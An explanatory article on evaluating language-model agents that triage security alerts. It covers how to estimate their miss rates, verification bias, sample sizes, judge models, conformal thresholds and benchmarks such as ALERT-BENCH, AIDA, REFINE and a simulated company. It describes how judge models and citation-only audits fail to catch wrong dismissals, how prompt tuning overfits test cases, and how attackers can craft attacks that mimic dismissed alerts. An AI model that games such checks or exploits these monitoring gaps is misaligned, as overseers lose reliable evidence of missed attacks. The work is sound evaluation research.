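In a simulated environment, researchers know which alerts are real, including those the model dismisses. For the benchmark on which they tested AIDA, Tsegai and colleagues replayed recorded computer activity through a live monitoring system so that its detection rules raised new alerts. They then matched each alert to a list of known attack events and hid the answers from the agents.

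Staging attacks makes the labels more certain but the test less realistic. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) staged attacks on virtual machines. For the triage task, they chose techniques that clearly showed a compromise, so that the labels would be beyond dispute, and they ran no other deliberate user activity during the attacks. On a real machine, an attack would be mixed in with a user's ordinary work. Even under these cleaner conditions, the models often reported benign activity as an attack.

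Public recordings let outsiders repeat a test, but they may provide few real alerts. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* took 35 alerts from the public dataset CIC-IDS2017, and only five were real, so a single miss changes the miss rate by 20 percentage points.

### Verification bias

Organisations that test a model on their own live alerts usually know whether nearly all the alerts it escalated were real, but they know this for almost none of the alerts it dismissed. Suppose a model escalates 1,000 alerts, of which analysts find 80 to be real, and dismisses 9,000. A reviewer checks a random sample of 90 dismissed alerts and finds one real case.

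People checked every alert the model escalated but only one in a hundred of those it dismissed. They found 80 real alerts among the escalated ones and one among the checked dismissals. Each checked dismissal represents 100, so the model missed about 100 real alerts, and the better estimate of its recall is 80 out of 180, or 44%. Counting only the checked alerts gives 80 out of 81, or 99%, because it leaves out the real alerts among the unchecked dismissals.

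This error is verification bias, and Begg and Greenes published the standard correction for it in 1983. Write *E* for the number of escalated alerts, *D* for the number dismissed, *u* for the share of checked escalated alerts that were real, and *v* for the share of checked dismissed alerts that were real. Then

recall = *Eu* / (*Eu* + *Dv*)

In the example, *Eu* is 1,000 × 8%, or 80, and *Dv* is 9,000 × 1/90, or 100. The formula also works when people have checked only some of the escalated alerts. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a medical illustration in which a scan flags 100 of 500 patients. Of those 100, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. The scan's sensitivity is 91% before correction and 57% after.

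The correction assumes that the checked alerts are typical of the unchecked ones with the same verdict, which holds if a reviewer draws dismissed alerts at random. The formula overstates the misses if analysts reopen the dismissals they doubt, and understates them if real attacks are the dismissals least likely to get a second look. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, give an example in which doctors sent only 471 of 2,688 patients who had a heart scan for the invasive test that settles the diagnosis. The scan's estimated sensitivity was 97.5% with no correction and 81.9% with Begg and Greenes' formula. A method that allows the doctors' choice to depend on whether the patient had the disease gave 71.2%.

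Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, relay the advice to give the definitive test to a random share of patients with negative results. That may mean a biopsy for someone who seems healthy. Rereading a dismissed slide or alert harms nobody, so triage teams have less excuse for skipping this check.

A random sample removes the bias, but the recall estimate is still very uncertain when the sample contains few misses. In the example, one of the 90 sampled alerts was a miss. The 95% confidence interval for misses in the whole pool runs from about 3 to about 540, so recall could be anywhere between 13% and 97%. Finding no misses would have given an estimated recall of 100%, and finding two would have given 29%. Cronin and Vickers cite a cervical cancer study of 435 women that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. One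 missed case among the women checked would have lowered it to 70%.

Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026) measured this spread in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, using data where they knew every answer. They tested an algorithm, not a language model, that searches hospital records for breast cancer that has come back. Its true sensitivity over three years was 63%. They then estimated the sensitivity using only the answers for every patient the algorithm flagged and a random 125 of those it didn't, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate was about 66%, but 95% of the estimates fell between 45% and 87%. A hospital would do this only once, so its estimate could fall anywhere in that range.

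Some teams check only the alerts the model flagged, so they can overlook real ones it dismissed. Among Farahat's job postings, nearly all of the model's flags were correct, but it missed 55% of the remote jobs. It caught short postings that mentioned remote work at the top and missed long ones that mentioned it once, which tended to be for better-paid jobs. A model might well miss an attack that leaves one line in a long log for the same reason. Farahat recommends checking both flagged and dismissed items, with readers who cannot see the outcome under study, and found some evidence that a reader who could see the salary coded the postings differently.

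### Test data the model has already seen

Language models are trained on much of the public web, where public test sets are also available. Anand and colleagues drew 26 of their 51 scenarios from OpTC, a large recording of computer activity from DARPA, the American defence research agency. OpTC's creators published a timeline of the attacks, so a model could have been trained on the answers as well as the logs. A model that has memorised a dataset may score well on it and still judge new alerts badly.

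The developer of an image classifier can list its training images. The British screening study used such a list to replace every woman whose mammograms had helped to train or test the system. A company that buys access to a general language model gets no such list, but it can test on private records that were never online, or stage new attacks.

The organisation can also contaminate its own test if staff adjust the prompt, the worked examples or the cut-off until the model does well on a set of alerts. The score on that set is then no longer a valid test of the model. Aslam and colleagues avoided this by setting their cut-offs on 150 separate cases before collecting the study data, and they did not change them afterwards.

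Splitting alerts by time into tuning and test sets is safer than splitting them at random. One attack in Yang and colleagues' data raised 1,101 alerts. Randomly dividing the alerts in half would put about 550 of these on each side, so the staff would be testing on an attack they had already tuned for. With a split by time, the team tunes on alerts up to June, say, and tests on those from July onwards, moving any attack that straddles the date wholly to one side. This also resembles real use, in which the model always processes alerts newer than its instructions.

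The tester should also limit the agent's searches to information that was available on the day of the alert. If the agent looks up an internet address today, a reputation service may list it as malicious, even though nobody suspected it when the alert came in.

A time split tests the model on the newest alerts, which are the least likely to be in its training data, but their labels are the least reliable because a breach may take a year to surface. By then the model's training data may include public reports of the attack, or the vendor may have replaced the model. A team can test on both old alerts with settled outcomes and recent ones that a panel has labelled. If the model does much better on the old alerts, it may have memorised them, or they may just have been easier.

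### Another model as the judge

Panels are slow and expensive, so an organisation may want a second language model to read the dismissed alerts and decide which were real. Fox and colleagues tested a similar arrangement in medicine, where some clinics use software to draft the doctor's note from a consultation and a judge model then compares the note with the transcript. The researchers paired correct notes with copies containing one error, and measured how often the judge scored the faulty copy lower. Guessing would give 50%.

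Eight versions of the judge picked the faulty note 79% to 94% of the time when the error was something added or altered, but 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission. Fox and colleagues suggest that a model asked whether anything is missing has no text to check. A judge from a second family of models was also worse at detecting omissions. Doctors in an earlier experiment were not, but they caught only a quarter to a third of errors of either kind.

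These results come from medical notes and may not carry over to security alerts. The main judges also answered without extended reasoning, so newer or slower ones may do better. Still, difficulty noticing omissions matters when a judge reviews dismissals. If an agent closes an alert because the login came from a company address, a judge can easily confirm the address but may miss that the agent never checked whether the account then created a new administrator.

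The judges improved when they listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Even with this approach, the more sensitive of two versions caught only 36.9% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of good ones. For an alert, the judge would list the checks the evidence calls for, then read the verdict and mark which ones the agent made.

If those rates held for the 9,000 dismissed alerts above, of which about 100 were real, the judge would flag 37 of the misses, overlook the other 63, and wrongly flag about 550 benign alerts. Treating its labels as correct would give a recall of 12%, when the true figure is 44%. If the judge shared a base model with the triage agent, it would probably overlook more misses, since the two would tend to make the same mistakes.

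A judge may be more useful for choosing which alerts people read. If reviewers read all of the nearly 590 flagged alerts, they would find 37 misses, compared with six or seven in a random sample of that size. They would still need to read a random sample of the unflagged alerts, weighting each by the number of alerts it represents. Tang and colleagues similarly used a risk score to choose which unflagged patients to check. In simulations where the score predicted the misses well, the confidence intervals narrowed by only about 4%, and on real breast cancer records the method gave no consistent gain over plain random sampling.

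## How many real cases a test needs

Once an organisation has labels it trusts, it can run the model on the labelled alerts and count the real cases the model dismisses. How precisely this measures the miss rate depends on the number of real cases in the test, because benign alerts do not affect the miss rate. A test on 100,000 alerts that include eight attacks measures it no more precisely than a test on those eight attacks alone. The other 99,992 alerts only show how much work the model would save.

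Medical researchers first decide how many patients with the disease they need, then work out how many people to recruit. *G6PD testing in support of treatment and elimination of malaria* does this for tests of an inherited enzyme deficiency. Measuring a sensitivity of about 90% with a 95% confidence interval ten percentage points wide requires 158 people with the deficiency. That means testing 790 people where 20% have it, and 1,580 where 10% do. If 0.1% of alerts were real, the same precision would take 158,000 alerts.

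The plan should also allow for lost cases. *REducing Colonoscopies in patients without significant bowEl DiseasE* is the protocol for a British study of stool and urine tests that could spare patients a colonoscopy. The researchers need 200 people with significant bowel disease, which means 1,053 participants if 19% have it. But they expect only about 55% to return usable samples, so they plan to recruit 1,915. A security team also loses cases when reviewers can't agree on a label or someone has already deleted the logs.

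### What a clean result rules out

Suppose the model catches all eight attacks. If its true miss rate is *m*, the chance of catching every one of *n* independent real cases is (1 − *m*)^*n*. The evaluator looks for the highest *m* that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *m*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving gives

highest plausible miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For eight cases this is 31%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the same formula for small drug trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect, and warns against concluding that such a drug is harmless.

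For larger tests, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − *m* is close to −*m* when *m* is small. This approximation is called the rule of three, and it works well above about 30 cases. Drug safety specialists use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, they can also apply it to a subgroup, such as one age group, using the subgroup's own, smaller *n*. Similarly, an organisation that makes a separate claim for each alert type needs enough real cases of each type.

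If the model misses a few cases, the evaluator finds the highest miss rate that would still produce that many misses or fewer 5% of the time. This is the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, method, which *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning* (Bujang, 2023) also uses to plan medical tests. The table gives these limits and the number of consecutive alerts that would contain, on average, each number of real cases.

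| Real cases in the test | Limit after no misses | After one miss | After two misses | Alerts needed at a 0.1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 47% | 60% | 8,000 |
| 19 | 15% | 23% | 30% | 19,000 |
| 66 | 4.4% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 66,000 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% | 299,000 |

Showing with 95% confidence that a model misses fewer than 1% of real cases takes 299 real cases without a miss. If about one alert in 1,000 is real, that means about 300,000 consecutive alerts. The number of real cases varies by chance, so a team that wants a 95% chance of collecting 299 should plan for about 330,000 alerts. If reviewers spent ten minutes checking whether each of 300,000 alerts was real, they would need 50,000 hours, or nearly 30 people working for a year.

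One miss raises the requirement from 299 cases to 473, and two misses raise it to 628. The company in the earlier example, which tolerates a 2% miss rate on attacks that begin with a reported email, needs 149 such attacks with no misses, 236 with one or 313 with two. It should choose one of these sample sizes before the test, because adding cases until the result passed would give a bad model several chances to pass by luck.

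The smallest possible test also often fails good models. A model with a true miss rate of 1% is well within the 2% limit, but it would catch all 149 attacks only 22% of the time. To give that model an 80% chance of passing, the company would need over 900 attacks and would have to allow about a dozen misses. Comparisons with a human reader can require even more cases. If radiologists miss 13% of cancers, the test might have to rule out a miss rate above 15%. A classifier exactly as good as the radiologists would then need a test with roughly 1,900 cancers to have an 80% chance of passing. At six cancers per 1,000 exams, that is over 300,000 exams.

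A test needs far fewer real cases when the comparator is weak. The security team in the earlier invented example catches 63% of attacks because it opens so few alerts. If a model caught seven attacks out of seven, that would be enough to show that it misses fewer than the team's 37%, provided the seven were typical of all attacks that reach the queue, including those the team never noticed. Seven cases would not be nearly enough to justify removing a person who currently reads every alert.

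### Tuning until nothing is missed

The experiments in *REFINE*, by researchers at the Chinese internet company Baidu and East China Normal University, had few real cases, and the researchers tuned the system on some of them. Their software rewrites the instructions that a language model follows when it triages a large company's alerts, and they ran it separately on four kinds of alert. For each kind, a model drafted instructions from 100 past alerts and the analysts' decisions on them. The software tried the instructions on small batches of the same alerts and had a model revise them after errors, giving priority to missed threats. Finally, it kept only the versions that missed no threat among the 100 and chose the one that got the most alerts right. If no version qualified, all the alerts went to people.

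The researchers then tested the chosen instructions on 150 later alerts of each kind. An alert counted as real if analysts had escalated it.

| Kind of alert | Real cases in tuning | Real cases in later test | Recall in later test | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | 50 | 66 | 1.0 | 4.4% |
| Suspicious programs | 40 | 60 | 0.807 | about 30% |
| Theft of stored credentials | 8 | 19 | 1.0 | 15% |
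| Contact with an attacker's server | 9 | 5 | 1.0 | 45% |

The recall figures are averages over three runs, and the last column applies the exact method to the later test, treating a recall of 0.807 as 12 misses out of 60. Perfect recall on five real cases is consistent with a true miss rate of 45%, so the miss rate could be higher for alerts about attackers' servers than for alerts about suspicious programs, where the failure was obvious. A model with no tuned instructions also caught all five, so the result can't show that tuning helped.

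The tuning results would prove little even with many more cases. For suspicious programs, the software produced instructions that missed none of 40 real cases. The formula would put the miss rate below 7.2%, but on later alerts it was 19.3%. The formula assumes that nobody used the cases to write the instructions, but the software revised the instructions until every case passed. In one run on credential theft, a version caught seven of the eight real cases and missed one involving a little-known program with a valid signature but no identifying details. The software tightened the rule for trusting programs, and the next version caught all eight. This shows that the revision worked on the missed alert, but it is no evidence about the next attack.

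Comparing the tuned instructions with no instructions gives a better idea of how much the tuning achieved. For suspicious programs, the tuned instructions raised recall from 0.813 to 1.0 on the tuning alerts, but only from 0.773 to 0.807 on later alerts, a gain of about two real cases in 60. A competing method did worse, missing 42.5% of the later real cases even when the researchers kept only versions of its instructions with perfect recall on the tuning alerts. Those versions had classified 99% of the tuning alerts correctly.

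The researchers acknowledge that perfect recall during tuning doesn't guarantee perfect recall on future alerts, and they plan to retune the instructions on recent alerts as conditions change. Each revision would then need a new test on alerts that weren't used to tune it. The researchers also repeated the tuning with a second language model and again reached perfect recall on all four sets, but measured it only on the tuning alerts. This shows the software can fit 100 alerts with either model.

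### Adding known cases to the test

Only real cases narrow the estimate of the miss rate, so a test can include every real case available and only a sample of the benign alerts. This is called enrichment. In *AMLworld-Compact*, Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues (2026) started with a synthetic set of just over a million bank transactions, of which 1,251 (0.12%) were money laundering. They kept all 1,251 and about 2,500 of the benign ones, so each language model had to judge 271 times fewer transactions. Recall was exactly what it would have been on the full set, because they kept every real case.

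The other measures need weighting, as in the correction for verification bias, so that each sampled benign alert counts for all those it represents. A model that flagged every transaction would be right 33.3% of the time on the reduced set without weighting, but 0.123% of the time on the full set. The seven language models that Nitarach and colleagues tested did little better than a model that flags everything. Six of them caught at least 97.8% of the laundering without worked examples, but only because they flagged nearly every transaction. The prompts did not identify the transaction to judge, so the result is a poor guide to what the models can do, but it shows why a test of misses also needs some benign alerts.

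Enrichment means running the model on fewer benign alerts, but someone still has to find 299 real cases. Teams tend to get them from old records, other organisations or staged attacks. Like seeded cases, these may be easier than the ones in the live queue. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, a review of image classifiers for chest X-rays, warns that developers' own test sets may contain more obvious disease than a screening programme would see, which makes the classifier look better. For *Digital Pathology with AI for Cervical Biopsies*, a study at one Norwegian hospital, the researchers deliberately included far more serious disease than a routine laboratory receives, so they do not treat the classifier's sensitivity as an estimate of routine performance.

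Suppose that 70% of the attacks in a live queue are obvious and 30% are subtle, and that a model misses 1% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones. Its true miss rate is 6.7%, but a test in which 95% of the attacks are obvious would give an expected miss rate of just under 2%. Adding more cases from the same source would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number. The evaluator should therefore report miss rates separately for easy and hard cases, and weight each by how common those cases are in live use. Where people overlook the hard cases, nobody knows how common they are, so the weights are rough guesses.

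Differences in where the real and benign cases come from can also distort the result. Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, set cut-offs for three image classifiers on deliberately mismatched Swedish mammograms and then applied them to a representative set. When the cancers came from one maker's machines and the healthy exams from another's, the change in the number of cancers found ranged from an 18% fall to a 20% rise, depending on the classifier and on which maker supplied the cancers. A security test that mixes attacks staged in a laboratory with benign alerts from the live network risks a similar distortion, because a language model could pick out the attacks by the laboratory's machine names alone.

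### Many alerts from one attack

The formula for a test with no misses treats each real case as an independent chance to fail, but alerts from the same attack may not be independent. Yang and colleagues examined three attacks that produced 1,114 alerts. If a model escalated all of them, the upper limit on its miss rate would be 0.27% with each alert counted as an independent case, but 63% with each attack counted as one case.

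The truth usually lies between the two. Statisticians estimate the effective number of cases as

effective cases = *N* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

where *N* is the number of alerts, *k* is the number per attack and *ρ* measures how alike the model's results are within an attack, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 300 alerts from 30 attacks, ten each, and a *ρ* of 0.5, the test is worth about 55 independent cases. A clean result then rules out miss rates above 5.3%, compared with 1% for 300 independent alerts. After a test with no misses, however, the data contain no information about *ρ*, so the cautious choice is to count 30 attacks, which gives a limit of 9.5%.

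In the *REFINE* tests, a single detection rule produced 137 of the 150 later alerts about credential theft. The researchers removed near-duplicates from the tuning alerts but not from the later ones, so the 19 real cases may come from fewer than 19 attacks. The true limit may therefore be above 15%.

If each attack counts as one case, some claims are impossible to prove from live records. The centre that Yang and colleagues studied had only 11 known successful attacks in four years, and at that rate it would need more than a century to collect 299. Such a centre can pool cases with other organisations, stage attacks, or make a weaker claim that a dozen attacks can support.

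### Running the same test more than once

A language model may give different verdicts on the same alert because the software running it usually picks each word partly at random. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters on 544 questions that people find easy, grouped in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on every repeated try and every variant in a family, the same five averaged 85.8%.

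These numbers may not carry over to triage. Kelly and colleagues built the families from questions that at least one model had got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, whereas security alerts are mostly text. But a team can easily copy the method by running each real case several times, and by changing details that should not matter, such as the machine's name or the order of the log lines, to see whether the verdict changes.

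Suppose a model always catches 50 of a test's 60 attacks and misses each of the other ten in one run out of ten. On average it misses one attack per run, a miss rate of 1.7%, but it misses none in 35% of runs. A team that ran the test three times and reported the best result would have a 72% chance of reporting a perfect score. The team should instead report the average miss rate over all runs and the number of attacks that the model missed at least once. Reviewers can then look for what the ten unstable cases have in common.

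Repeated runs do not add real cases, so if a model misses none of 60 attacks in five runs, the upper limit on its miss rate is still 4.9%. Nitarach and colleagues ran every language model five times on each set of transactions, and the standard deviation of the overall score was under half a percentage point in 26 of 28 combinations. However, a model can get the same score every time and still miss different transactions.

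### Setting a dismissal threshold from real cases

The test described so far applies to a model whose dismissal rules are already fixed. If the model scores how likely each alert is to be real, an organisation can also use labelled cases to set the score below which the software dismisses an alert. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a method for choosing this threshold so that the expected miss rate stays within a chosen limit.

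The team scores *n* real cases and picks the highest threshold that satisfies

(misses + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ limit

With a 1% limit and 299 real cases, the threshold may miss up to two of them, because (2 + 1) / 300 is exactly 1%. The extra 1 accounts for the next real case, whose score is not yet known. If that case is no different in kind from the other 299, it is equally likely to take any place when all 300 are ranked by score. The software will dismiss it only if it is among the lowest three, which has a 3 in 300 chance.

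The guarantee holds even if the scores are not accurate probabilities, but poor scores lower the threshold, so the software dismisses fewer alerts. The test needs a minimum number of cases because 1 / (*n* + 1) must be within the limit even when there are no misses. *ConfGuard* (2026), which uses the method to supervise language-model agents that maintain machinery, needs at least 19 cases for a 5% limit. A 1% limit needs at least 99. *ConfGuard* counts a machine's whole history as one case because the readings within it are related, and a security team should likewise count each attack as one case.

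A guarantee that the miss rate averages at most 1% takes 99 real cases, a third of the 299 in the table. It takes fewer because it covers only the average over all the sets of cases that a team might have collected, and any one team's threshold may be worse. If a team sets its threshold at the lowest score among 99 real cases, there is a 37% chance that the true miss rate is above 1%, and a 5% chance that it is above 3%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show a similar spread in an image model that outlines growths in the gut. They set a 10% limit on the share of each growth that the outline could miss, and repeated the procedure on 1,000 random splits of their data. The share missed averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many splits exceeded 10%. A security team has only one threshold and should want more certainty about it. If it sets the threshold at the lowest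 score among 299 real cases, it can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%.

A threshold can also meet the error limit and be useless, because software that dismisses no alerts cannot miss a real case. When Li (2026) applied the method to security alerts in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, one conventional machine-learning model met its error limit in one training run by passing every alert to a person, although this did not recur when Li retrained it. Li therefore recommends also setting a minimum share of alerts that the system must handle. Six language models, tested on three datasets at four error limits, stayed within the limit in 90.3% of combinations and handled an average of 83.4% of alerts correctly. The errors were attacks that the software assigned to the wrong type, so the results do not show how many attacks a dismissal threshold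 would miss.

The guarantee assumes that the next real case is no different in kind from the earlier ones, which statisticians call exchangeability. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) lists this assumption as a limitation of the method because real data may not satisfy it. In security it often fails because the company changes. In the later *REFINE* alerts about credential theft, 87.7% of the benign ones came from programs that were absent from the tuning alerts, such as newly installed security software. The instructions correctly dismissed 87.5% of benign alerts from familiar programs but only 47.4% of those from new ones. That failure was safe because it sent more alerts to people, but real cases can change too. Suppose a threshold misses 1% of familiar attacks, and then one attack in ten starts to use a new method that the model dismisses half the time. The overall miss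 rate would rise to 5.9%, and no calculation on the old cases would reveal the increase.

*Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) extends the guarantee to changed conditions, but only if the user already knows how much more or less common each kind of case has become. A hospital that replaces some of its scanners might estimate this. A security team can't do so for a new method of attack, because its records contain no such cases to give more weight to. An attacker can also break the assumption on purpose by finding out which alerts the model dismisses and making an attack look like them. The model might then miss nearly all of that attacker's alerts, even if its threshold came from 299 real cases.

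## Testing on recorded security alerts

Replaying recorded or simulated attacks is usually the first full test of a triage model, because a wrong dismissal harms nobody and the testers already know which alerts were real. In tests that several teams published in 2026, some language models missed more than half of the attack alerts, and others missed almost none. The tests differed in how much of the investigation the model had to do itself and in how well the attacks blended in with ordinary work, so a miss rate from one test is a poor guide to how another system will perform at another company.

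### Five agent designs on the same alerts

In October 2026, Tsegai and colleagues published ALERT-BENCH, a benchmark that covers the whole job of a first-tier analyst. An agent receives one alert, decides how to search the surrounding logs, and then dismisses or escalates the alert. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 came from attacks. The researchers ran five common agent designs on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, all with the same search tools.

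| Design | How it reaches a verdict | Attack alerts missed, out of 225 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then answers | 91 (40.4%) |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then reviews and revises its own answer | 115 (51.1%) |
| ReAct | Chooses each search after reading the last result | 116 (51.6%) |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict | 122 (54.2%) |
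| Chain-of-Verification | Writes and answers checking questions, then revises | 158 (70.2%) |

(The counts for Self-Refine and ReAct follow from the paper's other totals.)

Direct-Prompt, the simplest design, missed the fewest attacks and used the fewest tokens (word fragments). It used about 5,000 tokens per alert, while Chain-of-Verification used over 33,000.

The designs often missed different alerts. All five missed 26 of the attack alerts, but at least one design caught each of the other 199. A team that ran all five and escalated every alert that any of them flagged would have missed 11.6% of the attack alerts and reviewed 27% of the queue. So the logs held enough evidence to catch most of the attack alerts, but the designs often failed to find it or misinterpreted it.

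### What went wrong in the investigations

The researchers then analysed the records of all 6,235 investigations to see what the agents did before each verdict.

The agents usually dismissed an alert when their searches found nothing. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, and 30.3% when at least one did. But a search may come back empty because the agent looked at the wrong hour or the wrong machine. Further searching didn't reliably help. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, and 11.9% after two empty results.

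This is a correlation, and attacks that leave few traces may be harder to recognise anyway. Still, ReAct seems to have judged evidence about as well as Direct-Prompt when it had some, but it ended up with no records more often. On the 120 attack alerts where both designs found records, Direct-Prompt escalated 85 and ReAct 79.

Asking the agent to check its own work made the verdicts worse. Self-Refine's review changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 and making 79 wrong. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. Self-Refine mostly turned correct dismissals into escalations, which wastes analysts' time but does not hide attacks. Chain-of-Verification turned 79 escalations into dismissals, and the number of attack alerts the agent caught fell from 121 to 67. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the agent had found no new records since its first answer and was only reinterpreting what it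 had already read. A team that adds an instruction to "double-check before dismissing" could therefore easily miss more attacks.

The agents also did not consistently search more before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, although normally nobody checks dismissals. The five designs made between 0.86 and 1.25 times as many searches before dismissing as before escalating. Four of them found fewer records before dismissing. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because an agent that finds something suspicious tends to escalate. But none of the designs required a more complete investigation before dismissing an alert.

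### Requiring evidence before a dismissal

Tsegai and colleagues built AIDA to correct these faults. One agent, the Strategist, plans the searches and writes a proposed verdict, citing the evidence for it. Ordinary software runs the searches and records whether each one succeeded, failed or came back empty. A second agent, the Adversary, receives the proposed verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning, and looks for contradictions or missing evidence. A third, the Judge, then decides or asks for another round of searches, with a maximum of three rounds.

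The Judge can escalate an alert only on concrete evidence of an attack. To dismiss one, it needs evidence of a harmless explanation or an investigation complete enough to justify closing the alert. An empty search counts as a gap to fill. If the evidence supports neither verdict after the last round, the Judge must still choose one. A more cautious design would send those alerts to a person.

AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and escalated 18.4% of all alerts. The escalation rate was high because 18.0% of the alerts were real; only 12 of the 230 it escalated were benign. If only 0.1% of alerts were real and the error rates stayed the same, it would escalate about 1.3% of alerts, and roughly one in 13 of those would be real. Each alert cost about 11 cents and took 13 seconds. At that price, the centre that Yang and colleagues studied would spend about $2,600 a day on its quietest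 days, when it received 24,000 alerts.

AIDA made more than twice as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one (4.79 compared with 2.27). Three of its seven misses could not have been identified from the log line alone, because the same line, apart from the time and a process number, also appeared in benign activity.

The challenge and the separate Judge probably had little to do with the fall in misses. All 31 times the Judge overruled the Strategist, it correctly dismissed a benign alert that the Strategist had chosen to escalate, so these reversals prevented no misses. With GPT-4.1, the Judge never asked for a second round. On a smaller set with 54 attack alerts, the Strategist alone caught 50, as many as the full system, with less than a fifth of the tokens, though the full system reduced false alarms from five to one. The fall in misses more likely came from how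 the Strategist searches and from its instructions about empty results.

The researchers calibrated the agents' instructions on 170 other alerts from the same four-day recording, so the main test doesn't show how well those instructions work on other data. Website scanning caused 220 of the 225 attack alerts. Only two concerned the attacker gaining administrator rights, and AIDA missed one of them.

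The researchers ran AIDA with unchanged instructions on a second recording, which included data theft and had 20 attack alerts among 337. AIDA missed one of the 20. The Strategist searched for a web address that the attacker had requested only once, during a scan, and found only the original alert. All three agents then agreed to dismiss that alert. One miss in 20 independent cases is consistent with a true miss rate of up to 22%.

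GPT-4.1 is now old, and newer models may do better in any of these designs. AIDA's results depended heavily on the model. Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that anyone can download, had the same totals as GPT-4.1 on the smaller set, while Llama 3.1 8B caught only 5 of the 54 attack alerts. A team that changes the model inside a triage agent needs to repeat the test.

### Counting erased attacks

An analyst can discover an attack without seeing every alert from it. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, therefore counted the attacks that had no alerts left in the analysts' queue. Canale worked alone and simulated a company of 200 people, with systems modeled on what Google has published about its own. The simulation includes 26 types of attack, along with harmless activity that resembles them, such as nightly backups and engineers responding to an emergency.

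Detection software combines weak signals about a person, device or program into alerts. A language model then receives each alert with up to 25 of the events that led to it. In one two-day run, the software raised alerts for 39 of the 73 attacks. Canale tried two of Google's models as a filter on these alerts. The models could dismiss any alert as long as they stated at least 0.7 confidence.

| | Before the model | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 4 |
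|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms per day | 32.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Attack alerts dismissed, out of 59 | – | 31 | 21 |
| Attacks erased, out of 39 | – | 17 (44%) | 12 (31%) |

An attack counts as erased if the model dismissed every alert the attack raised. The example claim about reported emails defines a miss the same way. Each model removed about 90% of the false alarms but also erased between a third and nearly half of the attacks that the detection software had found.

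Counting dismissed alerts can hide the loss of a quiet attack, as in the data from Yang and colleagues, but it can also make a model look worse than it is. In a later experiment, Gemini 4 dismissed 109 alerts that showed attack activity, but at least one other alert from each attack reached a person, so no attack was missed entirely. The share of all alerts that a model closes is an even worse measure, because closing an alert raises it whether or not the alert is harmless.

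Canale's measure favours the model by counting an attack as caught if the model keeps a single alert from it, even though an analyst may not recognise the attack from that alert or may see it too late.

In their wrong dismissals, the models cited only events they had been shown. An auditor who checked only that the cited events exist would therefore have approved every dismissal that erased an attack.

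### A fixed rule in front of the model

Canale then limited which alerts the model could dismiss. The detection software gives each alert a risk score, and any alert at 0.9 or above goes straight to a person, as do a few rare and severe warnings. The model may dismiss a remaining alert only if its stated confidence that the alert is benign is at least 0.9. Canale also improved the detection stage so that attacks tended to raise several linked alerts.

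Over three simulated two-day periods, the software detected 127 attacks. The rule sent 102 of them to analysts whatever the model concluded, so the model's verdict mattered for only 25. Gemini 4 dismissed none of those and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. With no misses in 25 cases, the true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as 11%. Canale then generated three new periods without changing the configuration, and Gemini 4 dismissed 4 of the 23 attacks that depended on its verdict, or 17%. Canale concludes that the perfect score was specific to the first three periods and not a property of the system.

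The four erased attacks were 3% of the 128 that the software detected in the new periods. The rule therefore limited the damage mainly by keeping most attacks away from the model, whose verdicts on the rest were still unreliable. The same rule gave much less protection with a less capable model. A small model that Canale had trained on past alerts erased 15 of the 25 attacks in the first three periods. It output a confidence of 0.9 for every alert, because all its training examples did, so the confidence requirement never stopped it from dismissing an alert.

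The simulation produces about 49 attacks a day in a company of 200 people, far more than any real company would see. That provides plenty of attacks to test the model on, but the workload figures wouldn't apply to a live queue. The simulated logs are also unusually complete. None of these results involve an attacker who writes text to mislead the model, which Canale tested separately.

### Attack types the system has not seen

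Canale wrote 16 of the attack types before tuning the detection rules and the other 10 afterwards. Over the first three periods, the system detected 113 of 128 attacks of the earlier types (88%) but only 14 of 81 of the later ones (17%). Most of this loss happened before the language model was involved, because the detection software raised no alert for an analyst or model to judge. A miss rate based only on dismissed alerts would leave out all 67 undetected attacks of the later types.

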